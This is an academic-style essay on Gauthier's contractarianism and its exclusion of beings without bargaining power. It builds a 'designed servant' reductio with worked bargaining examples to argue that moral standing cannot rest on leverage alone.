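# Gauthier's exclusion of the powerless and the objection from designed servants

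## Morality as an agreement for mutual advantage

Mutual-advantage contractarianism is the view that moral constraints bind people only as terms of an agreement that serves each person's own interests. It descends from Thomas Hobbes. David Gauthier gave it its fullest modern statement in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and Jan Narveson defended a libertarian version two years later. On this view, people owe nothing to a being with whom no such agreement is worth making. Critics object that this would let people create useful servants with no power to bargain and treat them however they liked. Whether that follows depends a good deal on how Gauthier thinks the agreement works.

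Gauthier asks why a rational person who takes no interest in anyone else's interests should accept moral limits on what she does. He leaves open what real people care about, and assumes indifference because a justification that works for the indifferent will still hold when sympathy runs out. The opening chapter, which Farrelly (2004) reprints in *Contemporary Political Theory*, starts from David Hume's demand that a moral theory show every duty to be in the true interest of each individual. Gauthier thinks this demand is mistaken, because if duty and interest always coincided, nobody would need to talk about duty. He claims instead that a duty can leave you worse off on the day you perform it, even though it is to your advantage to be a person who accepts duties of that kind.

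Gauthier uses "rational" roughly as economists do. A rational agent does what best satisfies her own preferences, and "utility" measures how well they are satisfied. Such agents need no morality in a perfectly competitive market, where each trader pursues her own gain and the result is that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Gauthier calls such a market a "morally free zone". The thesis *Morals by Convention* sets out its demanding conditions: private ownership, private consumption, full information about production and prices, and no side effects on people outside the exchange. Morality is needed where those conditions fail.

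### How self-interest defeats itself

The standard model of the failure is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains it with Hobbes's state of nature, in which armed and suspicious people live without a government. Two of them, Ada and Ben, can each give up the use of force or stay armed. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their ranking matters. Ada's payoff is listed first.

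| | Ben disarms | Ben stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada disarms** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ada stays armed** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben disarms, Ada gets 3 by staying armed and 2 by disarming. If he stays armed, she gets 1 by staying armed and 0 by disarming. So she does better by staying armed whatever Ben does, and Ben can reason in the same way about her. They both stay armed and get 1 each. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, but each would have got 2 if both had disarmed.

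Ada and Ben can promise each other to disarm, but that alone doesn't solve the problem, because each still does better by breaking the promise. Hobbes raised this objection through a character he called the Foole, who grants that making agreements is sensible but asks why anyone should keep one when they would gain by breaking it. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign with the power to punish. Gauthier instead wants a reason to comply that holds even when no one enforces the agreement.

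### Constrained maximizers

To find that reason, Gauthier asks what sort of agent it is best to be, rather than which action is best. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever she expects to give her the most utility at the time. A constrained maximizer is disposed to keep mutually beneficial terms with others who share that disposition, even when breaking them would give her more utility. When she expects others to cheat, she behaves just as a straightforward maximizer would.

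The argument that this is advantageous assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is like. A straightforward maximizer then gets 1 from every encounter, and never the temptation payoff of 3, because nobody will disarm in front of her. A constrained maximizer gets 2 when she meets another of her kind and 1 otherwise. If the probability of meeting one is $p$, she expects $2p + (1-p)$, or $1+p$, which is more than 1 whenever $p$ is above zero.

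People are not transparent, so Gauthier's considered claim is the weaker one that constrained maximizers do better if there are enough of them and they are reasonably good at recognizing one another and spotting the rest. The payoffs in the table indicate roughly how good they must be. Say half the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability $r$, and otherwise both stay armed. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, he fools her with probability $q$. Her expected payoff is $1 + (r-q)/2$ and his is $1 + q$, so she does better only if $r$ is more than three times $q$. If constrained maximizers are rarer, the required ratio goes up.

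Mintoff reviews the main gaps critics have found in Gauthier's argument. Gauthier compares only two dispositions, when a third might be better than both. Two constrained maximizers might also never start cooperating, since each may be waiting until it expects the other to cooperate. Richmond Campbell proposes that they look for some independent trait, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second, and cooperate with whoever has it.

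A deeper worry concerns the step from disposition to action. As MacIntosh presents the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition because of its benefits, and once you have it, it is rational to act on it. You might accept the first claim and still think it is rational to cheat when the chance arises.

The objection from designed servants relies on the condition in Gauthier's definition that a constrained maximizer cooperates only if she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated. It doesn't depend on any of the gaps above, and it is compatible with his claim that constrained maximizers keep their agreements with each other.

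Of the terms that meet this condition, she keeps only those that come close to what a fair bargain would have given her. Gauthier therefore needs an account of where a fair bargain starts and how it divides the gains.

### The baseline and the Lockean proviso

The baseline is what each party has if they reach no agreement, and everyone's gains are measured from there. Suppose Ben has already carried off Ada's harvest when he proposes a deal. If the baseline is what each of them holds at that point, the harvest counts as his, and Ada gets a share of the gains from trade but not her harvest back. She might sign out of desperation, but Gauthier argues that she would have no reason to keep her word afterwards, and he wants an agreement that people comply with willingly.

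Gauthier therefore restricts what people may bring to the bargain by imposing the Lockean proviso. He adapts it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke on property. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, quotes the central formulation, that the proviso "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". The exception is when worsening someone else's situation is the only way to avoid worsening your own.

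"Worsening" has a technical meaning here. To find out whether Ben has worsened Ada's situation, you compare how she fares with how she could expect to fare in his absence. Had Ben not been around, Ada would have had her harvest, so taking it worsens her situation. If Ben has a good harvest of his own and declines to share it, she is no worse off than if he had never been there. He has failed to better her situation, which the proviso allows. (The test becomes awkward when the other party would not exist at all without you.)

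Gauthier derives a set of rights from this comparison. Without other people around, you could still use your own body and talents but not theirs, so each person has an exclusive right to her own powers. Someone who makes another person worse off for his own benefit owes her enough compensation to leave her with no net loss. Gauthier later adds exclusive property in land and goods, on the ground that secure ownership makes everyone more productive. People still come to the agreement with unequal strength and cleverness, and Gauthier thinks a starting point that ignored those differences would not treat people impartially as the agents they are.

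Gauthier treats the proviso as a condition people must accept before they can reach an agreement, which Lehning finds odd in a theory called morals by agreement. The parties could instead settle their basic rights in a first contract and then bargain over the gains from cooperation in a second. Gauthier answers that you can't say who the bargainers are or what they stand to gain until you have said what belongs to each. That seems right, but it means that the moral content of the final agreement depends a good deal on a rule the parties didn't bargain over.

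### Dividing the gain

Once the baseline is fixed, the parties have to choose among the many outcomes that would leave all of them better off. In Gauthier's account, each party starts by claiming as much as she can and then makes concessions. The most she can claim is the most the others could concede while still preferring to include her. If her participation adds nothing, that amount is no higher than her baseline, so she gains nothing from the bargain.

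Call the most a party could claim $m$, its baseline $b$, and what it ends up with $x$. Gauthier calls $m - b$ the party's stake, and he measures its concession as a fraction of that stake:

$$\text{relative concession} = \frac{m - x}{m - b}$$

A party's relative concession is the fraction of its stake that it gives up, which is 0 if it gets everything it claimed and 1 if it is pushed back to its baseline. Gauthier's rule of minimax relative concession is to choose the outcome at which the largest of these fractions is as small as possible. He reasons that the bargainers are equally rational, so none of them can expect another to make a larger concession than she would be willing to make herself. He also states the rule as maximin relative benefit, which makes the smallest proportional gain as large as possible. The two versions are equivalent because the fraction of its stake that a party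 gains is 1 minus the fraction it concedes.

In the simplest case, where $n$ parties can divide a fixed total $T$ however they like, the rule has them split the gain over the baseline equally. Each can claim $T$ minus everyone else's baseline, so all have the same stake $G = T - \sum b_i$. The largest fraction $(m_i - x_i)/G$ is then smallest when $x_i - b_i = G/n$ for everyone.

Suppose Ada can produce 40 alone and Ben 20, and together they can produce 100. Cooperation gains them 40, so Ada can claim up to 80 and Ben up to 60. The rule gives them 60 and 40, so each concedes half of the 40 at stake. An equal division of the whole product, 50 apiece, would make Ada concede three quarters of her stake and Ben only one quarter of his. The rule therefore preserves Ada's initial lead of 20, which is why the baseline needs so much care.

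The parties may have different amounts to gain. If Ada could gain at most 40 units of utility from a joint project and Ben at most 10, with a steady trade-off between their gains, the rule gives her 20 and him 5. Because Gauthier measures concessions as fractions of each person's possible gain, he can compare them without claiming that a unit of Ada's utility is worth the same as a unit of Ben's. The rule gives everyone the same proportional gain, and as large a one as possible, only under certain assumptions. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) notes that this result requires more assumptions than Gauthier first thought.

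Gauthier later gave up the bargaining account. In a 2013 article, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry summarizes, he describes the parties as cooperators who won't leave a possible benefit unused, rather than as maximizers haggling over shares. His new rule, maximin proportionate gain, maximizes the smallest proportion of its possible gain from cooperation that any party receives. For a freely divisible total, this still gives an equal split above the baseline.

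### Contractarianism and contractualism

Philosophers now usually reserve "contractarianism" for theories in this Hobbesian line and use "contractualism" for a rival family that goes back to Immanuel Kant and whose best-known modern members are John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Contractualists hold that principles must be justifiable to everyone as an equal, whatever their bargaining power. Rawls has the parties choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or social position, so that nobody can press an advantage. Scanlon asks which principles no one could reasonably reject. Gauthier's bargainers, by contrast, know who they are and what they have to offer. In the example above, a contractualist would ask why Ben should accept that Ada's head start counts in her favour, while Gauthier treats it as part of their starting point. Rawls thought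 it made no sense even to try to work out what each person would have had outside society and adjust their share to match.

Contractualism will look like the more decent view to most readers, but Gauthier can answer someone who asks why she should be moral at all, and the contractualist can't. If the contractualist tells her that her conduct must be justifiable to others as equals, she can reply that she doesn't care about justifying herself to them. The contractualist may call her unreasonable, but "reasonable" in this sense already presupposes a morality she hasn't accepted. Gauthier tells her that she will satisfy the preferences she already has better as a person who accepts constraints than as one who doesn't. In the chapter that Farrelly reprints, Gauthier claims that no other theory derives moral constraint from non-moral premises.

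The claim has limits even if the argument works. Anita Superson, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that it does not answer other sceptics, such as one who will act morally but sees no need for moral motives. One can also reject the challenge and hold that morality never had to be justified by its benefit to each individual. But anyone who accepts the challenge on Gauthier's terms must also accept that Ada's reason to restrain herself towards Ben is what she gains from his restraint towards her, and that the theory gives her no reason if she has nothing to gain.

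## Who is left out, and why being useful is not enough

### Hume's powerless creatures

The best-known example of beings with nothing to bargain with comes from Hume, more than two centuries before Gauthier's theory. In *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so much weaker than we are in body and mind that they can't resist us, or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treat them. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to give them "gentle usage", but that justice would not restrain us at all. They could own nothing against our will. They would have to give up at once whatever they had that we wanted, and their only protection would be our kindness.

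This follows from Hume's account of what justice is for. He thinks people have rules about property and promises only where those rules are useful, which is among people of roughly equal strength who would otherwise fight over scarce goods. A side that can take what it wants without inconvenience has no use for such rules. Hume says this is plainly our situation with animals. He says Europeans were tempted to see the people they called Indians the same way, and abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them. Men in many countries have kept women in a similar slavery, he thinks, but women can usually win over individual men and so break up the alliance against them. A physically weaker group can therefore still have enough influence to secure rights.

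Hume makes his imaginary creatures rational, so their weakness alone puts them outside justice. They can still be useful to us. They have things we covet, and Hume describes our dealings with them as command on our side and obedience on theirs, so they might well do a great deal of work for us without gaining a claim to anything.

Hume can still condemn cruelty to these creatures, because he thinks people naturally sympathise with others and counts humanity as a virtue separate from justice. Gauthier can't give this answer, because he argues from premises that leave sympathy out and treats the whole of morality roughly as Hume treats justice.

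### From mutual advantage to exclusion

The exclusion thesis is the claim that we owe nothing to a being with whom we cannot gain by mutual constraint. It follows from Gauthier's theory in a few steps. When Ada accepts a moral constraint, she gives up some of her options, and the way others behave in return makes up for the loss. If her restraint towards some being doesn't change how that being or anyone else behaves towards her, or if the change is worth less to her than what she gives up, she has no reason to accept the constraint. And because Gauthier recognises no other source of moral constraint, she owes the being nothing.

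The words "or anyone else" leave room for indirect duties, which concern one being but are owed to another. If Ada's neighbour owns a horse, Ada may owe it to her neighbour not to injure the horse. The exclusion thesis is about what Ada owes to the horse, and it would apply in full if the horse were hers and nobody else cared about it.

Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, points out that Gauthier's agreement is hypothetical. Gauthier asks what terms it would be rational to accept, and we can ask that on behalf of a being that can't speak or sign. An inability to consent therefore doesn't explain why his theory leaves out animals or people with severe mental disabilities. Epicurus, by contrast, did hold that nothing is just or unjust in relation to creatures that could not make contracts about not harming one another. According to Eggers, the question is what a being must be like for others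 to be willing to make terms with it. A being that is able to consent could still be left out if it had nothing that gave others a reason to want its agreement.

Gauthier himself writes, in the chapter that Farrelly reprints, that only beings whose capacities are roughly equal or "mutually complementary" can expect co-operation to benefit all of them. Humans benefit from their dealings with horses, but they don't co-operate with horses and may not benefit them. Where the parties are unequal, one of them may do best by coercing the other, and "on our theory would have no reason to refrain". We can condemn coercion wherever it occurs, but Gauthier holds that outside a context of mutual benefit our condemnation has no basis in rational morality, so the coercer can ignore it without making a mistake.

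The Lockean proviso doesn't protect those who are left out. Gauthier says it would have no force among beings, "however rational", who can't hope to engage one another in a venture for mutual advantage. He also says his theory has no place for duties that transfer benefits without increasing them, or for duties that don't assume something in return.

He applies this to people as well as horses. Technology used to make more and more people productive, he argues, but now, especially in medicine, it allows growing transfers to people who lower the average level of well-being. These people, he writes, "are not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory". In a note, he says the main problem is people with disabilities who need services that cost more than anything they could ever produce, rather than old people, who have paid for their care by working earlier in life.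 He complains that talk of enabling people with such disabilities to "live productive lives" conceals an issue that nobody wants to face. Later in the book, in a sentence that Eggers quotes, he places animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

These passages give two different grounds for leaving someone out. The people in Gauthier's note are left out because they would take more out of co-operation than they put in. The horse puts in a good deal, but it is left out because we can get the benefit without its agreement. Gauthier makes this second ground clearer in a later example about purple people and green people. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, in a 1990 critique that Farrelly also reprints in part, summarises the lesson as being that morality does not limit what the purple people do to the green people if the purples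 have nothing to gain from the greens, or can gain from them without having to contribute to their well-being.

Buchanan points out that if every moral right depends on being able to contribute, researchers would violate nobody's rights by using people who can't contribute in experiments on pain, or by shooting them to test new bullets. He takes Gauthier to require only the potential to contribute. If Gauthier required actual contributions, even healthy children would have no rights until they began to contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the severely disabled, the global poor and animals among those whom contractarianism may leave out. The inclusion of the global poor is striking because most of them work. If they're left out, it must be because the rich could do without them or could get what they produce on almost any terms.

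Cohen (2016), also a contractarian, argues in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* that the theory is more inclusive than Gauthier and its critics sometimes suggest. He thinks it can support equal standing, in some respects, for all human persons, and enough standing for many animals to require what we would ordinarily call decent treatment, though he accepts that some beings may have more standing than others. But this disagreement is about which beings fall under the exclusion thesis, and a critic can still test the thesis by describing a being that does.

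### Narveson's two reasons for accepting morality

Narveson reaches a similar result from a slightly different starting point. In *The Libertarian Idea*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says people accept morality because they are "vulnerable to the depredations of others" and because they can all gain by co-operating. Neither reason gives us grounds to come to terms with a being that can't prey on us and whose products we can have without its co-operation.

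Narveson applies this to animals in his essays on animal rights. He argues that people in general have nothing to gain by agreeing not to kill or use animals, and that animals couldn't make or keep such an agreement anyway. A rational servant could understand and keep an agreement, so only the first reason could exclude it, and only if people would gain nothing by offering it terms. Narveson defends the exclusion of animals, and protects infants by a separate argument about the interests of other people.

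The encyclopedia suggests that a libertarian morality results when the main motive for agreement is fear of other people, and that a more supportive morality becomes possible when the main motive is the benefit of working together. If that's right, the capacity to do harm matters more in Narveson's theory than in Gauthier's. A libertarian contract is first of all a mutual promise not to attack. A being that could never attack has nothing to promise, so the more harmless a servant is, the less reason anyone has to include it.

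### Contributing, threatening and withholding

Buchanan says a being has "strategic capacities" if it can contribute to others' welfare or harm them, and can use these powers to influence how rational and self-interested agents behave. He contrasts theories that base rights on strategic capacities with subject-centred theories, which base rights on something about the individual herself, such as her needs or her being a person, regardless of how she can affect others. Within the first group he distinguishes Hume, whose test is the capacity to harm, from Gauthier, whose test is the capacity to contribute.

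The words about influence in Buchanan's definition are easy to pass over, and they matter a good deal here. A being might contribute enormously and influence nobody, because its contribution arrives however people treat it. So it helps to ask three separate questions about any being:

- **Contribution.** Are others better off with it than they would be without it?
- **Threat.** If others treat it badly, can it make them worse off than they would be without it?
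- **Withholding.** If others treat it badly, can it keep back a benefit that they would otherwise get from it?

Leverage is the ability to make others better or worse off depending on how they treat you. Having it means being able to threaten them or withhold a benefit from them. Being able to contribute isn't a form of leverage, although you can only withhold a benefit that you could have provided.

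| | Contributes | Can threaten | Can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled worker who is free to quit | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Raiders who will stay away for a price | No | Yes | No |
| Hume's creatures, if we put them to work | Yes | No | No |
| A person too disabled to produce anything | No | No | No |
| A useful servant that works however we treat it | Yes | No | No |

The ability to harm others gives a being leverage only if whether it harms them depends on how they behave. An epidemic can kill millions of people, but we can't bargain with it, because nothing we offered would change what it does. The German contractarian Peter Stemmer thinks a being belongs to the moral community only if it has interests, power and reason. Eggers argues that power almost entirely determines which beings belong. A being must have some interests, but it needs only enough reason to adjust its behaviour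 to that of others, since otherwise it has nothing to offer in return. He therefore thinks it misleading to list the three as separate requirements.

The harm must also be serious to the people deciding whether to make terms. Eggers cites Hobbes's remark that some beasts, such as lions and bears, are stronger than any single human, but that people in leagues and societies have more power than the ungoverned strength of beasts. The town makes the rules, and a bear that can threaten a lone hiker can't threaten a town with rifles.

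Withholding also has two parts: the being must be able to refuse, and its refusal must deprive the other side of something that force or a substitute can't easily replace. A worker can quit, but has little bargaining power if the employer has a hundred others waiting for the job. If they all refuse together, the employer can't easily replace them. Eggers makes this point when he says that contractarian agreements will take account of beings that can provide benefits otherwise out of our reach. The horse's strength benefits us, but we can get it by force once we have a harness and a fence.

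Eggers thinks Gauthier dismisses horses too quickly. Horses seem to distinguish people who treat them well from people who don't, and they give something back to those who do. Owner and horse keep up the relationship because both benefit, so he thinks we can reconstruct it as the result of a hypothetical agreement. He adds that animals and small children can offer some things, such as affection, that nobody can get by force.

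This correction is fair, and it fits the distinction between contributing and withholding quite well. A horse that works badly for a cruel owner has some leverage over him, which gives him some reason to be kind. But he has that reason only as far as the horse's goodwill is worth more to him than what he gives up by being kind. If he wants a plough pulled and the whip works just as well, the horse's preference for kind owners gives him no reason to be kind. Eggers himself makes a version of this objection to two other writers, Chris Tucker and Chris MacDonald. He says they show that animals can benefit us and can co-operate, but don't ask whether we could get the same benefits equally well, or even better, without co-operation.

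"Reciprocity" could mean either of two different tests. A contribution test gives moral standing to whoever makes others better off, while a bargaining test gives it to whoever others have reason to reach an agreement with. A useful servant that works no matter how its owners treat it clearly passes the contribution test but fails the bargaining test.

Buchanan's own classification helps to explain why people confuse the tests. He distinguishes two versions of the idea that rights depend on contribution. In the version he calls fair reciprocity, people who benefit from others' contributions to a joint enterprise owe them something. This rests on fairness, and it covers the servant, at least if fairness doesn't require the contribution to be voluntary. In the version he calls self-interested reciprocity, which he attributes to Gauthier, people have rights because others need their co-operation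 and must grant them rights to get it. Buchanan writes that those who can't contribute get nothing on this view because they have nothing to bargain with. That is true, but the servant does contribute and still has nothing to bargain with.

Gauthier counts a venture as fully co-operative only if each participant willingly interacts with the others, and forced labour doesn't meet that description. This answers a defender who might say that anyone who puts 50 units of work into a co-operative venture must be a participant in it. The theory would treat the servant's output much like the output of a well-tended field. To say that the servant has earned a share, Gauthier would need the fairness principle, which is the kind of moral premise he set out to do without.

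### What happens to the shares when one side can use force

A numerical example using Gauthier's bargaining rule shows the difference. Suppose Ada and Ben can each produce 10 alone, and together they can produce 100, to divide however they like. If neither can force the other to work, each has a baseline of 10. Co-operation adds 80, which the rule splits equally, so each ends up with 50.

Now suppose that Ada can force Ben to work. Together they could still produce 100, but forcing him uses up 20, because she has to build fences and watch him, and he works less well than he would willingly. Ada keeps the remaining 80 and Ben gets 0. If these are their baselines, an agreement under which Ben works willingly would gain them only the 20 that force wastes. The rule splits that gain equally too, so Ada gets 90 and Ben gets 10.

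Finally, suppose that Ada loses nothing by compelling Ben. She can then have the full 100 without his agreement, so her baseline is 100. Nothing Ben could offer would make her better off, so they have nothing to bargain over.

| | Baselines (Ada, Ben) | Gain from agreement | Final shares (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada can't compel Ben | 10, 10 | 80 | 50, 50 |
| Compulsion costs 20 | 80, 0 | 20 | 90, 10 |
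| Compulsion costs nothing | 100, 0 | 0 | 100, 0, with no agreement |

Ben is equally productive in every row. Without him Ada has 10, and with his willing help the pair could make 100, so he adds 90 to what she could produce alone. His share falls from 50 to 10 to 0 because he becomes less able to keep those 90 units from her. If compulsion costs $c$, and it still pays Ada better than working alone, the baselines are $100 - c$ and 0. The shares are then

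$$\text{Ada: } 100 - \frac{c}{2}, \qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{c}{2}.$$

Ben gets half of what it would cost to force him. His share doesn't depend on the 90 he adds. If he became twice as skilled and the pair could make 200, but forcing him still cost 20, he would still get 10 and Ada would get 190.

The middle row assumes that the bargain starts from what Ada could get by force. If the Lockean proviso applied, it would rule out that starting point, because Ada would be improving her position by leaving Ben with 0 when he would have had 10 in her absence. The baselines would go back to 10 each and the shares to 50 each. But Ada can get 80 by force and only 50 on those terms, so she has no self-interested reason to accept them. This is the case Gauthier describes, in which one party benefits most by coercing the other.

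Gauthier thinks that people won't willingly keep an agreement that builds in the results of force. But with these numbers, Ben gains nothing by refusing any deal that starts from 80 and 0, because Ada can go on compelling him and keep her 80, which is more than the 50 she would get from an equal split. His refusal has some power only if compulsion reduces her gains by more than 50. Suppose it reduces them by 60, leaving her 40. If Ben will work willingly only for an equal split, he can offer her 50 instead, and she does better by accepting if she believes he means it. She could be just as stubborn, though, and hold out for 70. The weaker party may therefore be able to insist on a fair starting point when using force greatly reduces the stronger party's gains, but this stops working as the reduction shrinks, well before it reaches zero.

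Rawls described the principles of division that result from this sort of unrestricted bargaining as "to each according to his threat advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the phrase to explain why contractarians look for some constraint on the starting point. But the constraint has to appeal to Ada, who would lose by it, as well as to Ben.

The numbers leave out the servant's upkeep. If Ben has to eat in order to work, Ada will feed him, and she might feed him rather well if well-fed workers produce more. She chooses the amount that brings her the largest return, as she would when deciding how much oil to put in a machine, so the food is not a share of the product. If she discovers a way to get the same work out of him on half the food, she has no reason, on Gauthier's account, to go on giving him the other half. She would have a reason if she had agreed the amount with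 him, because a constrained maximizer would keep the agreement.

### Leverage depends on the arrangement

In practice, compelling adult human beings takes a lot of effort and resources. They run away, hide what they know, break tools and band together, and much of the most valuable work needs initiative that guards can't force out of them. Gauthier thinks that Western societies grew rich by discovering how to make each individual's efforts for his own good benefit everyone else, and he credits this with freeing people from many of the coercive bonds of earlier societies. If someone fears that his theory would license slavery among ordinary people of similar abilities, he can reasonably answer that $c$ in the example is usually high for such people. But this answer protects people only as far as $c$ happens to stay high.

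Buchanan argues in detail that whether someone can contribute also depends on decisions people make. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to take part in an economy that runs on written contracts and instructions, but perfectly able to take part in a hunter-gatherer society. A society that chooses a more complicated scheme of co-operation may produce more for those who can manage it, but it leaves some people unable to contribute who could have done so under a simpler scheme. More capable people may prefer the complicated scheme because they gain more from it when less capable people are not there to slow things down. Buchanan thinks the choice between schemes is itself a question of justice, because it decides whose interests count for more. If a theory gives rights only to those who can contribute under a given scheme, we cannot use it to judge whether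 that scheme wrongly shuts anyone out.

The same holds for the capacity to withhold, perhaps more strongly, since one side can often change it on purpose. A law that lets workers quit makes them harder to compel, and a law that returns runaways to their masters makes them easier to compel. Neither law has to change how much anyone can produce. An employer who trains a replacement for every worker reduces what each worker can demand, even though they are all as skilled as before.

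Ada therefore has a reason to spend resources on making Ben easier to compel. She ends up with 90 when compulsion costs 20, and would have 100 if it cost nothing, so removing Ben's remaining leverage would be worth up to 10 to her. If she started out unable to compel him at all, removing his leverage would be worth up to 50.

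## The designed-servant argument step by step

Ada has to give something up to take away Ben's leverage, and he will resist while she does it. She could avoid both problems by making a worker who never had any leverage. The designed-servant argument starts from that possibility. It is a reductio of the exclusion thesis, which means it is an argument for rejecting the thesis because an unacceptable conclusion follows from it.

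### The premises and how they fit together

1. We owe nothing to a being without leverage.
2. A maker can decide whether the being it makes has leverage.
3. Making a being without leverage wrongs no one who has moral standing, that is, no one to whom others owe duties in her own right.
4. Once the being exists, its maker may use it without limit.
5. It is unacceptable that people may make such beings and use them without limit.

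Therefore (1) is false.

Premise (1) restates the exclusion thesis in terms of leverage, since we gain nothing by restraining ourselves towards a being that has no leverage.

Premise (4) follows from (1) together with some assumptions the list leaves unstated. One is that (1) covers the whole of morality. Rawls says that we don't seem to owe animals strict justice, but that it is certainly wrong to be cruel to them, because their capacity for pleasure and pain imposes duties of compassion. Someone who agrees with him could accept (1) as a claim about justice and still reject (4). Gauthier can't, because he means his agreement to ground all of morality.

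Even when (1) covers every duty, the step to (4) needs two more assumptions:

- **(A)** An act is wrong only if it breaks a duty that we owe to someone.
- **(B)** Nobody with moral standing has a claim that limits how the maker uses the being.

Gauthier is committed to (A) because he recognises no moral constraints except the terms of an agreement, and we owe those to the other parties. (B) describes the case and rules out the neighbour who owns the horse, along with anyone else whose interests the agreement protects and who would mind what happened to the servant.

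Let $U$ be the claim that people can make powerless beings and may use them without limit. The argument then has this form:

$$(1) \land (2) \land (3) \land (A) \land (B) \;\Rightarrow\; U$$

$U$ is unacceptable by premise (5), so at least one of the five claims on the left must be false. The argument is valid in this form, but its validity doesn't determine which of the five to give up. A critic who rejects (1) has to defend the other four.

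Two acts can each be permissible on their own but not in sequence, as with drinking and then driving. This doesn't undermine the argument, because (4) is already about what the maker may do *after* making the being. If making the being is permissible, and using it is still permissible once it exists, then making it and then using it is permissible.

Each of the main replies gives up a different claim:

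| Reply | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Gauthier's own rules forbid making such a being | (3) |
| Other people's concern, insurance or a convention protects the servant | (B), and so (4) |
| No one can make a being that is useful enough and also lacks leverage | (2) |
| The conclusion is harsh, but we should accept it | (5) |
| Moral standing depends on something other than leverage | (1), as the critic wants |

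### Where the steps come from

The political philosopher Brian Barry supplied much of the case against theories of this kind. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his book *Theories of Justice* (1989), he suggests reading Hume's account of justice as a theory of when moral constraints will actually work. He thinks this reading explains why victors in battle traditionally killed, raped, enslaved and robbed the defeated, why European settlers came close to exterminating the native peoples of North America and Australia, and why humans have treated other animals as they have. In each case, one side was strong enough to take what it wanted and had little to gain by holding back.

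These conditions are unobjectionable as an explanation of what people did. But if a philosopher offers them as an account of what people owe one another, the theory has no ground for condemning the strong in the cases where the weak most need protection. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, identifies this as Barry's main reason for rejecting justice as mutual advantage. Where power is very unequal, the stronger side can dominate instead of co-operating, so it will accept only terms that leave it at least as well off as domination would, and those terms may be deeply unjust.

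Barry also considers whether animals could earn protection by behaving well. People can train some animals to observe constraints, and benefit from doing so. But Barry thinks it would be anthropomorphic to regard a trained animal as taking part in a shared moral practice in return for good treatment. A maker would probably build designed servants to follow rules too. If a servant would follow the rules however badly its maker treated it, it isn't obeying in exchange for good treatment, even if it is intelligent enough to understand such an exchange.

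Buchanan points out that who can contribute depends on the scheme of co-operation people choose. His example, in the extract that Farrelly reprints, is the legal category of incompetence. Modern societies class children and many people with intellectual disabilities as incompetent in all matters, and so bar them from making contracts, buying and selling property and, in some cases, marrying.

A society could say that it excludes these people for their own protection. Buchanan doubts that protection is the only motive, because if it were, the more capable members might well choose simpler rules that let more people in. He concludes that a theory based on reciprocity is at best radically incomplete, because it can't be used to judge the choice of scheme.

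This is close to premise (2), but Buchanan describes choosing rules for people who already exist. Someone with dyslexia has a life and interests before anyone decides how much reading the economy will require. Buchanan's conclusion is also more modest than the reductio's. Gauthier could accept that his theory is incomplete and try to add an account of how to choose between schemes. But if the reductio works, an addition won't help, because (1) itself is false.

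According to *The Social Contract Tradition by Will Kymlicka (Part 2)* (2009), a blog summary of his essay on the social contract, the political philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that contractarians who follow Hobbes rely on people being roughly equal in their power to harm one another. The young, the old, the sick and the disabled may not have this power, so others could ignore them. Technology can reduce the inequality, for instance by giving disabled people abilities they would otherwise lack, or increase it if only some people have access. If technology can change how much power existing people have, it might also determine how much power a new being has from the start.

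The designed-servant argument extends the objection in these texts by supposing that someone creates the powerless beings on purpose. Barry's victims were already there when stronger people arrived, Buchanan's are people whom a complicated economy excludes, and the technology in the summary of Kymlicka strengthens or weakens people who already exist.

### What design adds to the familiar objection

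Critics of contractarianism usually cite infants and people with severe disabilities. Lister names Buchanan, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen and Martha Nussbaum among those who say, as Barry does, that a contract based on mutual benefit leaves severely disabled people outside justice. Since that objection is well known, one might ask why we need to imagine designed servants.

One reason is that in the familiar cases, usually nobody chose the powerlessness. If a child is born with a severe disability, for example, Gauthier's theory gives the other members of society no reason to pay for her care. A defender can say that self-interest can do only so much for the unlucky, and that kindness will have to do the rest. Designed servants aren't unlucky in this way, because someone decided to make them powerless and profits from that decision. In Buchanan's case, more capable people choose a complicated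 economy for its benefits and the exclusion of others is mostly a side effect, whereas a maker who designs a servant to have no leverage intends the exclusion.

Infants grow up, and people with very severe disabilities are a small part of any population, so a contractarian can treat both groups as exceptions to a theory that works for nearly everyone else. The number of designed servants, however, would depend mainly on how much they cost to make and how much they produce. If they were cheap and useful, they could soon outnumber the people who made them. The theory would then exclude most of the beings to whom it might apply, and it would be hard to call them exceptions.

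The theory also gives people a reason to make designed servants. Caring for someone who can't produce anything is a burden, whereas the maker of a designed servant gains, and gains more the less leverage the servant has. In the earlier example, where compelling a worker cost 20, a design that removed the need for compulsion would be worth 10 to Ada for each worker.

Suppose that developing such a design costs 9,000, far too much to spend on controlling one worker. Ada pays this only once and can use the design in every servant she makes. If she deals with each servant separately and each is worth the same to her, she breaks even at 900 servants, and with 1,000 she is 1,000 ahead. More generally, if the design costs $D$ and compulsion would otherwise cost $c$ per worker, she gains from the design when the number of servants is greater than $2D/c$. Someone who plans to make a great many servants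 can therefore gain by removing even small amounts of leverage.

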